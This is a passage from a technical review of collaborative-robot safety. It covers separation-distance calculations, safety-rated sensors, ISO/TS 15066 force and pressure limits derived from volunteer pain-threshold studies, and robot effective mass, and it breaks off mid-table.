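*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (Escaida Navarro, Mühlbacher-Karrer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of short-range sensors for robots, calculates a much smaller distance of 0.236 metres for a UR10e arm moving at 5 metres per second. The survey states that it leaves out the intrusion distance and the uncertainty about the person's position because both depend on the sensor. The figure also has other problems.

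In the example, the arm stops in 100 milliseconds over 50 millimetres. But at constant deceleration, an arm that stops from 5 metres per second in that time travels 250 millimetres. The 100 milliseconds and 50 millimetres may be limits set on the arm's stopping time and distance, since Escaida Navarro and colleagues introduce them as configurable safety parameters. If so, the safety controller would slow the arm until it could meet both limits, which at constant deceleration is about 1 metre per second, so the arm would never reach 5.

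The reaction time in the example is 4 milliseconds, or two cycles of the robot's control loop, which leaves no time for a sensor to detect anyone. The sum also omits the 50 millimetres that the example lists for uncertainty in the robot's position. The total of 0.236 metres includes only the person's travel (0.166), the robot's travel while reacting (0.020) and the stopping distance (0.050).

The result is 0.49 metres with a stopping distance of 250 millimetres and the missing term restored. A sensor delay of 0.1 seconds would add another 0.66 metres, because the arm and the person would be approaching each other at 6.6 metres per second. The total would be about 1.15 metres, nearly five times the published figure, even without the two terms that depend on the sensor.

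### Fixed zones or a distance that moves

The simplest way to apply the formula is to calculate one distance for the worst case and mark fixed zones around the robot. A laser scanner typically monitors an outer warning field, where the arm slows if a person enters, and an inner protective field, where it stops.

Fixed zones take up a lot of floor space. The scanner detects where the person is but doesn't account for where the arm is, so the zone has to allow for every position the arm could reach. In Svarny and colleagues' set-up, the protective distance was 1.17 metres and the arm could reach 0.8 metres, so a zone measured from the robot's base had to extend at least 1.97 metres. A person standing behind the robot would stop it even while it was working on the far side of its table.

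The alternative is to measure the gap between the person and the nearest part of the arm, and continuously recalculate the permitted speed. Pupa and colleagues limit only the part of the arm's velocity that points towards the person. They tested this on a small Pilz arm that swung back and forth while motion-capture cameras followed a marked rod representing a worker's right arm. The robot slowed as it swung towards the worker and sped up once it was moving away. When the permitted speed fell to a fifth of the planned speed, the robot stood still for about 1.5 seconds while the software searched for another path. Pupa and colleagues caution that considering only one direction from each section of the arm to the person could be unreliable for safety.

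A simpler compromise keeps the scanner's two fields but raises the speed gradually between them. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) uses a linear ramp, from a standstill at the edge of the protective field to normal speed at the edge of the warning field. In the worked example, a ramp from 0.36 to 1.09 metres would allow 0.60 metres per second at a distance of 0.80 metres, compared with 0.65 under the full formula. The ramp therefore sacrifices little speed, provided both ends are set correctly.

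To choose those places, the same study uses a camera to record where people spend time in the cell. Software turns the recording into a heat map, proposes new fields and speeds, and compares them with the old ones on cost, cycle time and floor space. The camera is used only to plan the layout. The laser scanner still monitors the cell, so an unusual visitor would still trigger a stop, as long as the new fields satisfy the formula.

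Kumar, Arora and Sahin (2019), in *Speed and Separation Monitoring using on-robot Time-of-Flight laser-ranging sensor arrays*, compared fixed distance thresholds with thresholds that changed with speed. A UR10 arm packed ten products into a box while a person walked a set route through its workspace. Three rings of eight short-range laser sensors on the arm measured the distance between the arm and the person directly. With fixed thresholds, the arm slowed at 1.1 metres and stopped at 0.5 metres. A scanner measuring from the base had to allow for another 0.82 metres of reach, so its thresholds were 1.92 and 1.32 metres.

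Over 45 runs, the robot worked faster with the rings than with the scanner. Of the rules for setting thresholds, the one that used both the robot's and the person's speeds made the arm move most smoothly. A rule that ignored the person's speed was the most productive with the rings but scored lower for safety.

That safety score is the squared distance divided by the tool's speed, so it does not measure whether the arm could have stopped in time. In the scanner runs, the robot also reacted to a replay of recorded movements rather than a live person. The rings had a typical error of 63 millimetres, partly because eight sensors leave blind spots between them. Even so, the advantage of measuring from the arm comes largely from geometry, because sensors mounted there do not need the extra 0.82 metres.

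### Tracking points on the body

Svarny and colleagues went further and measured distances to individual parts of the body. They used a KUKA LBR iiwa, a collaborative arm that moved at up to 1 metre per second. A depth camera, which records the distance to each point in its image, covered the workspace. A neural network called OpenPose located points such as the nose, elbows and wrists in the images. The robot moved objects between two places, and a person regularly reached in to replace one of the objects.

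The arm could stop or slow to 0.42 metres per second, a speed at which the researchers judged contact acceptable for the body but not the head. They compared five rules. The distances below exclude the allowances they added for the volume of the body and the arm around each tracked point.

| Rule | Measured from | Robot slows at | Robot stops at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Base | — | 1.97 m |
| 2 | Base | 2.13 m | 1.40 m |
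| 3 | Nearest tracked moving part | — | 1.17 m |
| 4 | Nearest tracked moving part | 1.33 m | 0.60 m |
| 5 | Nearest tracked moving part | 1.33 m | 0.60 m, for the head only |

The robot performed the task 20 times and was fastest under rule 5, with rule 4 also ahead of the other three. In a recorded run under rule 5, the thresholds with the allowances included were 1.58 metres for slowing down and 0.85 metres for stopping. When the person's elbow came closer than 0.85 metres, the arm carried on slowly. When the head did, it stopped. (A table in the same paper gives 1.44 and 0.71 metres for the nose and the end of the arm, and Svarny and colleagues do not explain the difference.)

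These distances are probably too short for a real installation. The reaction time of 0.1 seconds covers the robot's response after the software issued a stop, but does not seem to include the time the camera and neural network needed to find the person. Another 0.1 seconds would add 0.26 metres to the required distance at full speed. The researchers also set the uncertainty of the person's position to zero and relied on the allowances for body volume instead, although a camera can misjudge depth too.

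The software also ignored any body point that the network reported with a confidence below 0.6, because many of these were false. This prevents needless stops, but the software would also ignore a real hand that the network was unsure about. The robot could block the camera's view of the person. The prototype had no safety rating, and the researchers kept the arm's own collision detection switched on as extra protection.

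The separation distance can be adjusted for particular parts of the person or robot. In an earlier version of the experiment, described in *Toward safe separation distance monitoring from RGB-D sensors in human-robot interaction*, Švarný, Straka and Hoffmann (2018) added 15 centimetres to the distance for the head, and 10 centimetres around the robot's hand to represent a sharp tool. They used Nao, a small humanoid robot, and chose the thresholds arbitrarily because the robot was too weak to hurt anyone.

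### Planning around the person

Later work has tried to avoid slowdowns by planning better paths. Faroni and colleagues had ten people assemble parts beside a UR10e while it moved 16 objects into boxes. Each person did the task twice, once with a planner that took the shortest path and once with a planner that accounted for the slowdowns a nearby person would cause. With both planners, the robot continuously adjusted its speed to its distance from the person. The second planner cut the average time from 166 to 135 seconds and raised the average distance between person and robot from 0.96 to 1.07 metres.

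The trial compares two planners, so it does not show how continuous monitoring performs against fixed zones. In the experiments, Faroni and colleagues also set the person's speed to zero in their distance formula, because that speed is hard to predict when planning a path. They use the same formula to limit the robot's speed while it moves, and it isn't clear whether they restored the person's speed for that use. Setting it to zero in the worked example would shrink the distance from 1.09 to 0.45 metres.

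Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, argue that assuming a person moves at constant speed causes unnecessary stops. Their controller also uses the person's acceleration to predict how small the gap would become if the robot began a worst-case stop, and adjusts the robot's motion to keep that gap large enough. They compared two versions with a standard industrial SSM module, in simulation and on a UR10e arm, and report that one version varied the arm's speed while keeping it close to its planned path. The benefit depends on good tracking, because small errors in measured position become large errors in estimated acceleration. The prediction can also be wrong if the person changes direction just after the measurement.

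### Which sensors have a safety rating?

None of these calculations helps if the sensor misses the person, so the sensor needs a performance level too. Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2025 edition ties SSM to these reliability requirements more explicitly than ISO/TS 15066 did. They also list new information that the integrator must give the user, including response times, stopping distances and the number of people the monitoring allows for.

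Safety-rated light curtains and laser scanners have long been available. A light curtain is a row of beams that triggers a stop when something interrupts one of them. A scanner sweeps a laser across a flat area and times the reflections. Neither has to recognise a person, because anything unexpected in the field can trigger a stop. Designers can list the likely faults, such as a dirty window or a dead laser, and build in a test for each.

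A scanner's main weakness is that it covers only one plane. Motion and Mechatronics' *Robot Safety is Now 3D* (2026) points out that scanners miss people and obstacles outside that plane. Sensors that cover a volume can detect a torso or an outstretched arm directly, which reduces the intrusion distance. SICK, a German sensor maker, says that for this reason its safeVisionary2 camera, which measures depth by timing the return of its own light, allows shorter safety distances in many cases. SICK also suggests monitoring the space at head height, so that the robot stops only if someone puts their head into its work area. This resembles rule 5 in the keypoint experiment but doesn't require a neural network to identify the head.

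According to Drives & Controls' *First 3D ToF camera opens up a new dimension in safety* (2026), the camera has performance level c. This level is one below the default for a protective stop, so an integrator who relied on the camera alone would have to justify the difference.

Some systems reach level d by duplicating their parts. Veo's *FreeMove® Advantages* describes a level d, Category 3 system that continuously calculates where the robot could move next and stops it if a person is too close. Each depth sensor has two imagers so that the system can check every pixel, and a separate safety processor compares the computer's two motherboards. Robots use the same two-channel principle for their own speed limits. Veo's claims refer to the 2011 standard and the 2016 specification, so a buyer would need to check them against the 2025 text.

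More certified products arrived in 2026. Sonair's ADAR One, a 3D ultrasonic sensor, received certification for uses up to performance level d and SIL 2, the corresponding grade in a related family of standards. Vision Systems Design's *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System* (2026) announces a system that creates a 3D safety zone around an existing industrial robot, slows the robot as a person approaches and stops it if they come too close. These makers' announcements do not show how much the products shorten the distances in working factories.

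Integrators also need to know where to place a 3D zone. *3D detection zone* (2026), from the German accident insurers (DGUV), describes a virtual-reality study of how to apply ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards, to such zones, and of how people might bypass them. Test subjects did assembly work, taking turns with a robot at a turntable, while a simulated sensor above the robot monitored a cylindrical zone with a cone on top.

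### Why learned detectors are harder to certify

An ordinary camera has no built-in way to guarantee that its picture is current and correct. A neural network that finds people in the picture adds a harder problem, because it can miss someone even when every component is working, and a test for faulty components will not reveal the mistake. Adding a second copy of the network would help little, since both would probably miss the same person.

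Testing alone cannot easily fill the gap. A detector would have to run for about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or some 340 years on a single robot, to show with 95% confidence that it stays within the level d limit of one such failure per million hours. The test conditions would also have to match the workplace. Makers of conventional sensors instead list the possible faults and analyse how the device responds to each, but nobody has an equivalent list of the ways a network can misread an image.

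*Monitoring RAS operation*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues, offers guidance on using neural networks and widely available cameras to measure the distance between a robot and its operator. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* uses learned models to locate people and raises the robot's speed when every part of the body is far enough away. COVR's *Test 3D Safety Sensors in Speed and Separation Monitoring Cobot Applications* describes a validation procedure in which a high-speed camera records whether the robot keeps its distance in a chosen set of hazardous situations. This procedure can expose a bad system, but it can miss failures in situations that nobody thought to include.

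Another option is to combine a learned detector with rule-based methods, including conventional motion detection, as the German research organisation Fraunhofer does in its PROTECT project. The system distinguishes people from automated vehicles, so the robot can keep its full speed when only a vehicle approaches. Fraunhofer names certification, especially of AI components, as one of the obstacles.

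Sonair, which has its own product to promote, recommends a stricter separation in the Machine Design interview *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor*. It advises keeping the certified safety channel independent of any learned perception, so that a mistake by the AI cannot disable the safety function. A certified sensor also has a known maximum response time, which is an input to the distance formula. A learned detector could then slow the arm early to avoid an abrupt stop, while the certified sensor would still stop it if the detector missed someone. But the protective distance would have to be calculated for the certified sensor, however well the learned detector performed.

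## How hard may a robot touch a person?

Speed and separation monitoring stops an arm before it reaches anyone. Power and force limiting (PFL) lets the arm touch people, so the integrator must know how much force a body can take and how fast the arm may move without exceeding it. ISO/TS 15066 set limits for 29 areas of the body, drawing on tests of when pressure begins to hurt. Hartmann and colleagues found that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 keeps the same values.

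### Brief blows and clamping

The specification sets separate limits for transient contact (a brief blow) and quasi-static contact (trapping). Contact counts as transient if it lasts less than half a second, according to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026). The specification allows about twice as much force and pressure in transient contact, because tissue tolerates a short load better than a long one.

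The limits also differ between body regions. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces values from the specification, and the table shows some of them. The transient force is twice the quasi-static force, except for the head. Stiffness is the force needed to compress the region by a millimetre, and effective mass is the mass with which the region resists a push.

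| Body region | Quasi-static force | Transient force | Stiffness | Effective mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | 130 N | 150 N/mm | 4.4 kg |
| Face | 65 N | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 10 N/mm | 40 kg |
| Lower arms and wrists | 160 N | 320 N | 40 N/mm | 2 kg |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg |
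| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 440 N | 50 N/mm | 75 kg |

A body part's effective mass can differ greatly from its weight. Zanella and colleagues explain that a forearm weighs about 1.4 kilograms but has an effective mass of 2, because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. A thigh weighs about 10 kilograms but counts as 75, the weight of the whole body, because a standing person's leg cannot recoil from a blow.

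The head and face have stricter limits. The limit there is no higher for a short blow than for sustained contact, so contact with the face must stay below 65 newtons, less than a quarter of what a hand may take. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition requires a specific risk assessment for contact with the head or face. An integrator can sometimes keep the arm below head height, or can stop it whenever the head comes close, as Svarny and colleagues did.

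All these limits are meant for collisions. Zanella and colleagues point out that current standards barely cover deliberate, prolonged contact, such as a person and a robot carrying a part together. Repeated loading could strain muscles and joints even if the force never exceeded a limit.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

An integrator can limit the arm's speed but cannot directly set the force of a collision. To relate speed to force, the specification models a collision as two blocks with a spring between them. The blocks have the effective masses of the robot, mR, and the body part, mH, and the spring has the stiffness of the body region, k.

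The robot's block moves at speed v towards the other block, which is at rest. On contact, the spring compresses, slowing the robot's block and pushing the other one forwards. The force peaks when the spring is shortest, which is the moment when both blocks move at the same speed. Their total momentum has not changed, so this shared speed is:

mR × v ÷ (mR + mH)

The blocks now have less kinetic energy than the robot's block had at the start. The spring holds the difference, which comes to:

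½ × μ × v², where μ = (mR × mH) ÷ (mR + mH)

The quantity μ is called the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than either of the two masses. A spring that pushes with force F stores an energy of F² ÷ 2k. Setting the two energies equal and solving for the speed gives:

v = F ÷ √(μ × k)

Setting F to the force limit for a body region gives v, the highest speed at which the arm may hit it. The table applies this to an arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms.

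| | Hand | Chest |
|---|---|---|
| Transient force limit | 280 N | 280 N |
| Stiffness | 75,000 N/m | 25,000 N/m |
| Effective mass of the body part | 0.6 kg | 40 kg |
| Reduced mass | 0.57 kg | 8 kg |
| Highest permitted speed | 1.36 m/s | 0.63 m/s |
| Compression at that speed | 3.7 mm | 11.2 mm |
| Time from first touch to peak force | 4 ms | 28 ms |

A robot arm may hit a person's hand at more than twice the speed allowed for the chest, even though the force limits are equal and the hand is three times as stiff. The hand is so light that the arm knocks it out of the way, whereas the chest barely moves and so absorbs much more of the energy.

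The speed limit applies to how fast the arm and the body part approach each other. If a worker moves a hand towards the arm at 0.5 metres per second, the arm may move at only 0.86 metres per second.

The force on the hand peaks after 4 milliseconds, which is about two cycles of a UR10e's control loop. Detecting the collision would come too late to reduce the peak by much, so the arm has to be moving slowly enough before it touches anyone.

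*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) criticizes the specification as highly conservative for assuming a fully inelastic collision, in which the bodies do not bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues show that bouncing does not affect the result, because it happens after the force has peaked. The derivation above supports this, since it stops at the moment of greatest compression, though it assumes that no energy is lost before then.

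### When the body part cannot move away

The robot's speed limit of 1.36 metres per second for contact with a hand is safe only if the hand is free to move. At that speed, a 10-kilogram arm has 9.2 joules of kinetic energy, and only 0.5 joules go into compressing a free hand. If a wall is just behind the hand, much of the rest could go into crushing the hand.

Zanella and colleagues model a trapped body part by making its mass infinite. The reduced mass then equals the robot's effective mass, and all the arm's kinetic energy goes into the tissue. With the quasi-static limit of 140 newtons, the highest speed for a trapped hand is:

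140 ÷ √(10 × 75,000) = 0.16 m/s

This is about an eighth of the speed for a free hand. For a trapped chest, the same calculation gives 0.28 metres per second.

Zanella and colleagues criticise the specification for lowering the force limit in such cases without changing the mass. With its ordinary mass of 0.6 kilograms, the hand's speed limit would be 0.68 metres per second. By the infinite-mass calculation, a robot arm moving that fast would press a trapped hand with about 590 newtons, more than four times the quasi-static limit. For the chest, treating the mass as infinite lowers the speed limit only from 0.31 to 0.28 metres per second, because a 40-kilogram mass recoils little anyway.

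If an integrator cannot rule out trapping and does not know which body part the arm might hit, they have to assume the worst case, a trapped face. The speed limit for the 10-kilogram arm is then 0.08 metres per second. Zanella and colleagues calculate a limit of 0.10 metres per second for a Franka Emika Panda, a lighter arm.

### Small contact areas

The same force does more damage through the corner of a bracket than through a soft pad, because the corner presses on a smaller area. Zanella and colleagues compare a needle with a foam ball that delivers the same energy. The needle's pressure exceeds 1,000 newtons per square centimetre and causes sharp pain, while the ball's stays below 50 and causes little or no pain.

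The specification therefore limits pressure as well as force. Pressure is force divided by area, so a pressure limit p over a contact area A permits a force of A × p. The speed formula becomes:

v = A × p ÷ √(μ × k)

The integrator has to meet both limits, so the lower speed applies. Suppose the transient pressure limit for the hand were 400 newtons per square centimetre, an invented figure. The 10-kilogram arm would then have these limits:

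| Contact area | Force the pressure limit permits | Tighter limit | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm² | 800 N | Force (280 N) | 1.36 m/s |
| 0.7 cm² | 280 N | Both equal | 1.36 m/s |
| 0.1 cm² | 40 N | Pressure | 0.19 m/s |

The last row could describe an edge 1 millimetre wide and 1 centimetre long. Rounding or padding that edge until its contact area is 0.7 square centimetres would allow seven times the speed. A larger area would not allow any more speed, because force would then be the tighter limit.

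Zanella and colleagues treat the force values in the specification as conservative for a contact area of at most 1 square centimetre, and argue that doubling the area allows twice the speed. This follows from the pressure formula, but the doubled speed would take the force above the listed limit, so an integrator who has to respect both the force and pressure limits cannot use it.

The formula also should not be used to find a safe speed for a blade. ISO/TS 15066 covers only blunt contact, and integrators must avoid sharp contact in all cases (Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues, 2022).

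### How heavy is a robot arm?

The calculations so far have taken the robot's effective mass as given. The specification estimates it as half the mass of the arm's moving parts plus the full mass of the load, including the tool and workpiece. An arm with 16 kilograms of moving parts and a 2-kilogram load would have an effective mass of 10 kilograms.

This rule gives the same effective mass for every pose and direction, but the real value varies. If you push the tip of an outstretched arm sideways, the arm swings around its base fairly easily. It feels far heavier if you push the tip straight towards the base, because the joints are lined up and can hardly give way. Someone standing in line with the arm would be hit by that larger mass.

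A more exact formula, which the roboticist Oussama Khatib developed, takes this into account:

m = 1 ÷ (uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u)

Here u is the direction of the impact, M describes how the arm's mass resists movement at each joint, and J relates the speeds of the joints to the speed of the contact point. The expression in brackets is the acceleration that a force of one newton would cause at that point, so the effective mass is greater when this acceleration is smaller.

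*Notion on the Correct Use of the Robot Effective Mass* (Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues, 2021) compared Khatib's formula and the half-mass rule with pendulum measurements of effective mass on a KUKA LWR IV+ and a Franka Emika Panda. Khatib's formula differed from the measured values by 1.1 to 7.8%, while the half-mass rule could produce errors large enough to affect safety.

The rule usually overestimates the mass, which makes the arm slower than necessary. Zanella and colleagues calculated Khatib's effective mass for a Panda across its workspace, in 20 directions at each position. With the rule's constant 5.5 kilograms, the average permitted speed was 57% of what those masses allowed for a blow to the chest, and 90% for a blow to the hand. But in poses where the real mass is higher than the rule's estimate, the rule permits too much speed.

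The chest and hand limits differ because of the reduced mass. Halving the effective mass of the arm in the worked example, from 10 kilograms to 5, would raise its speed limit for the chest from 0.63 to 0.84 metres per second. The limit for a free hand would rise only from 1.36 to 1.40, because the hand's small mass largely determines the result. For a trapped hand, the robot's mass matters more, and the limit would rise from 0.16 to 0.23.

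Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose lowering the arm's effective mass through software, and demonstrate the method in simulations of a Panda and a simpler three-joint arm. Their controller makes the arm yield to an outside force as if it were lighter, which would permit higher speeds. But the permitted speed would then depend on the controller responding correctly within milliseconds of contact. If the standard controller ran this function, a fault could raise the effective mass above the value used to set the speed limit, so the function would need its own safety rating.

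### Measuring contact on a finished installation

Because these calculations are approximate, integrators also measure the force and pressure of contact. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition newly requires these measurements for such applications and includes an informative annex on how to make them.

The integrator identifies places where the arm could hit or trap someone, then puts a measuring device there and runs the robot into it. Inside the device, a spring imitates the stiffness of the body region, and a sensor records the force over time. A damping pad on the front imitates soft tissue. To measure pressure, the integrator lays a thin film over the pad. The film darkens where the pressure is higher, and a scan shows whether the pressure under a small edge exceeded the limit even though the total force was acceptable.

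The force curve usually has a sharp peak, followed by a lower, steadier section if the arm keeps pressing. In their 2022 study, Kirschner and colleagues used a device from the safety-equipment maker Pilz. The device's software compares the early part of the curve with the transient limit and the later part with the quasi-static limit, whether or not a real body part could have moved away.

How the device is mounted therefore affects what the test represents. A device fixed to a table cannot recoil, so it represents a trapped body part. A movable device recoils by an amount that depends on its mass. The one used in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) had a mass of 5.3 kilograms, nearly nine times the effective mass of a hand. By the two-mass formula, a 10-kilogram arm moving at 1.36 metres per second would hit such a device, fitted with a spring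 as stiff as a hand, with a force of about 690 newtons, compared with about 280 newtons for a free hand.

Hartmann and colleagues note that integrators also rely on experience to choose where to measure. They suggest that simulations could identify the critical points and eventually replace many of the physical tests. That would require models that predict contact forces much more accurately than the two-mass formula does.

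### Four robots, two positions

In a 2022 study, Kirschner and colleagues tested that formula on a case the specification does not classify clearly. Many collaborative arms back off when they detect a collision, so an arm may trap a hand against a table for only a fraction of a second. The specification defines quasi-static contact in one place as contact with a body part that cannot recoil, but elsewhere adds that the force must last for an extended time. A short squeeze meets the first definition but not the second. A white paper from the certification company TÜV Austria classifies contact of up to half a second as transient if the person can withdraw afterwards.

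In a study by Kirschner and colleagues, the speed limit for a UR10e was 1.25 metres per second if the integrator treated the person's hand as free to recoil, and 0.28 metres per second if the integrator treated the hand's mass as infinite. The researchers did not test the higher speeds because they expected forces above 500 newtons, the most their device could take.

They ran four robots into the device at the lower speeds, once at a central position in the workspace and once 10 to 20 centimetres farther from the base. The transient limit for the hand is 280 newtons.

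| Robot | Speed | Force at the central position | Force farther out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Robots UR10e | 0.28 m/s | 316 N | 230 N |
| Franka Emika | 0.40 m/s | 289 N | 228 N |
| KUKA LWR iiwa 14 | 0.36 m/s | 368 N | 279 N |
| Techman TM5-700 | 0.28 m/s | 427 N | 292 N |

All four robots exceeded the 280-newton limit at the central position, even though they moved about 8% slower than the formula allows for that force. Position alone changed the force by 27 to 46%, which a single effective mass cannot account for. Every measured force was above 140 newtons, the quasi-static limit.

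A better estimate of the robot's mass made matters worse. For the Franka arm, Khatib's formula gave 2.9 kilograms instead of 5.5, which raised the permitted speed to 0.55 metres per second. The measured forces rose to 413 and 347 newtons. (One of the researchers owned shares in Franka Emika.)

The half-mass rule's high estimate had probably been compensating for the push of the arm's motors, which the model leaves out. The model treats the arm as a block that coasts into the hand, but a real arm's motors can keep driving it forwards until the robot detects the collision and brakes. Kirschner and colleagues write that an adequate model would need to include how sensitively the arm detects contact and how far it travels while braking. Correcting only the mass can therefore remove an unintended safety margin.

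For a trapped back, however, the formula overestimated the force. At the speeds calculated, every measured force was more than 100 newtons below the 420-newton limit, so the robots could have moved faster. The formula is useful for understanding what makes a collision worse and choosing a first speed to test, but these results are a strong reason not to rely on it for a trapped hand.

Finding an acceptable speed by measurement is slow. Kirschner and colleagues needed about six trials, or 0.87 hours, for one position and one body part, without measuring pressure. At that rate, testing two body parts at each of three positions would take more than five hours. The researchers argue that repeating this after every change makes flexible robot cells uneconomical.

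One proposal is to measure each robot model in advance and publish maps of the force it produces at different speeds and positions. An integrator could use the map to choose a starting speed, then confirm it in a few trials. The example map, for the Techman arm, covers only two positions. A map might also not hold after a gripper change, which could alter both the effective mass and the contact area.

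## What evidence stands behind the force and pressure limits?

The pressure limits for clamping in ISO/TS 15066 come from work at the University of Mainz, where researchers measured the point at which slowly applied pressure begins to hurt. The force limits, and the higher limits for brief blows, come mainly from older literature. Later experiments on volunteers suggest that many of these limits are above the point at which most people feel pain.

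### How the Mainz study measured pain

*Kollaborierende Roboter* (Muttray, Melia and colleagues, 2014) describes tests on 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66. Fifty-seven were men, and 40 worked in the metal industry. The researchers tested 29 points on each person's body, including the forehead, the chewing muscle of the jaw, the abdomen and the fingertips, and tested each point three times.

In the tests described in DGUV's *Pain threshold map*, a machine pressed a plunger against a volunteer's skin, increasing the force by 2 to 5 newtons per second. The plunger had a square base 14 millimetres wide with rounded edges. Cushions held the volunteer still, and the volunteer pressed a button when the feeling of pressure turned into pain. A sensor recorded the total force, and a thin film on the plunger recorded how the pressure varied across its surface. The table shows results for two of the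 points.

| Point and measurement | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chewing muscle, force | 9 N | 15 N | 26 N |
| Chewing muscle, peak pressure | 34 N/cm² | 66 N/cm² | 182 N/cm² |
| Fingertip, force | 35 N | 58 N | 102 N |
| Fingertip, peak pressure | 84 N/cm² | 185 N/cm² | 341 N/cm² |

Sensitivity varied greatly between volunteers. The least sensitive tenth withstood at least five times as much pressure on the jaw as the most sensitive tenth. Men and metalworkers had higher thresholds than the others, while age made little difference.

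### From a range of thresholds to one limit

A standard needs a single number for each point, and Muttray and colleagues left that choice to the ISO committee. According to Behrens and Pliske's *Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019), a report on later experiments by Fraunhofer and the University of Magdeburg, the specification uses the 75th percentile of the thresholds. Three-quarters of the measured thresholds are therefore at or below the limit.

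The Mainz figures support this. If the thresholds follow a log-normal distribution, a common pattern for measurements with a few very high values, the 75th percentile would be about 113 newtons per square centimetre for the chewing muscle and 255 for the fingertip. The specification's limits are 110 and 270.

About three-quarters of the volunteers would therefore have felt pain from contact at the limit. For many people the pain would be slight, because the volunteers stopped each test when they first felt pain. But a person at the 10th percentile would feel pain in the jaw at 34 newtons per square centimetre, less than a third of the limit.

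If the committee had chosen the 10th percentile instead, nine people in ten would have felt no pain at the limit. The jaw and fingertip limits would be less than a third of their present values. Where pressure determines the permitted speed, the arm would also have to move at less than a third of its current speed.

### Which limits come from measurements?

DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) explains that specific pressure values from the Mainz study went into the standards documents. According to DGUV's page on the pain threshold map, force limits from the study went into them too, but the figures make this unlikely. At the 90th percentile, the Mainz volunteers felt pain at 102 newtons on the fingertip and 26 on the chewing muscle. The specification allows 140 newtons for the hand and 65 for the face.

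The force limits seem to come from earlier recommendations by the accident insurers, for which IFA searched the literature for injury data. Muttray and colleagues quote the criterion in those recommendations, which ruled out bleeding wounds, fractures and other lasting damage to the skeleton and was much more permissive than a pain threshold. Behrens and Elkmann (2019), in *From Head to Toe*, give the onset of pain as the criterion for the whole table in the specification, but they also describe the table as a mixture of verified values from volunteer studies and unverified values from the literature.

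The limits for brief blows are even less certain, because the specification mostly sets them by doubling the clamping limits. Behrens and Elkmann searched more than 800 sources for better data, looking for ethically approved studies in which volunteers suffered nothing worse than a bruise. They found only a few such studies on impacts and concluded that the limits could not be derived from the literature.

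### Hitting volunteers with a pendulum

Fraunhofer and the University of Magdeburg therefore ran their own experiments between 2015 and 2019, with funding from the accident insurers. Behrens and Pliske list five groups, with 112 volunteers in total. One follow-up project tested 20 more people and, DGUV reports, estimated limits for untested body parts from anatomically similar ones. The final study tested those parts directly, except for the neck muscle. Physicians ruled out testing it because pressure on nearby nerves could make a volunteer lose consciousness, so its limits are estimates based on the chewing muscle.

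For clamping, the researchers used the same kind of machine as the Mainz study. For impacts, they built a pendulum with a mass of about 6 or 16 kilograms that struck the volunteer at up to 1.25 metres per second. An operator released it from a slightly greater height each time until the volunteer said "stop". The pain threshold lay between the last painless blow and the first painful one, so the researchers used the midpoint as their estimate. Volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so that they would not tense their muscles before a blow.

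The researchers used two contact surfaces, a metal square like the Mainz plunger and a soft foam disc 30 millimetres across. At all 28 points, it took more force to cause pain with a brief blow than with slow clamping, and more with the foam disc than with the metal square.

In these results, the ratio of the impact limit to the clamping limit with the foam disc averaged 1.8, close to the factor of two, but ranged from 1.1 at the temple to 2.8 at a finger joint. Doubling the clamping limit is therefore reasonable on average but a poor rule for individual body parts. It allows too much force on the abdomen, where the measured ratio was 1.3, and is stricter than necessary for the fingers.

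The next table compares the specification's force limits, as Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi reproduce them, with those of Behrens and Pliske, who also used the 75th percentile.

| Body region (point tested) | Clamping: specification | Clamping: Behrens and Pliske | Blow: specification | Blow: Behrens and Pliske |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face (chewing muscle) | 65 N | 50 N | 65 N | 70 N |
| Chest (breastbone) | 140 N | 90 N | 280 N | 110 N |
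| Abdomen | 110 N | 60 N | 220 N | 80 N |
| Lower arm (forearm muscle) | 160 N | 100 N | 320 N | 170 N |
| Hand (back, non-dominant) | 140 N | 140 N | 280 N | 250 N |
| Thigh | 220 N | 160 N | 440 N | 220 N |

The two sets agree well for the hand, the part of the body that probably comes closest to a robot most often. They disagree most about blows to the chest and abdomen, where the specification allows more than two and a half times as much force. The highest pain threshold that the researchers recorded for a blow to the abdomen was 183 newtons, so a blow at the limit of 220 would probably have hurt all 20 people they tested there. (If someone felt no pain even at the pendulum's full speed, the researchers recorded the force of the last blow, so a few true thresholds may be higher.)

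Adopting the lower limits would slow robots considerably. In the two-mass contact model, the specification allows an arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms to hit the abdomen at up to 0.78 metres per second. A limit of 80 newtons would reduce that to 0.28 metres per second.

In 2022 the Fraunhofer group published a statistical model based on the same measurements. It can calculate limits for any percentile and, at points where sex appeared to affect the threshold, for any mix of men and women. The group's proposed limits still use the 75th percentile and assume that 70% of workers are men. Most of these limits are close to the 2019 figures.

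### Two laboratories, two sets of pressures

Behrens and Pliske also repeated the Mainz clamping test on a control group of 11 people, using a plunger of the same shape. The resulting pressure limits were much lower than the Mainz limits at soft parts of the body but similar where bone lies just under the skin.

| Point | Limit from the Mainz study | Limit from the control group |
|---|---|---|
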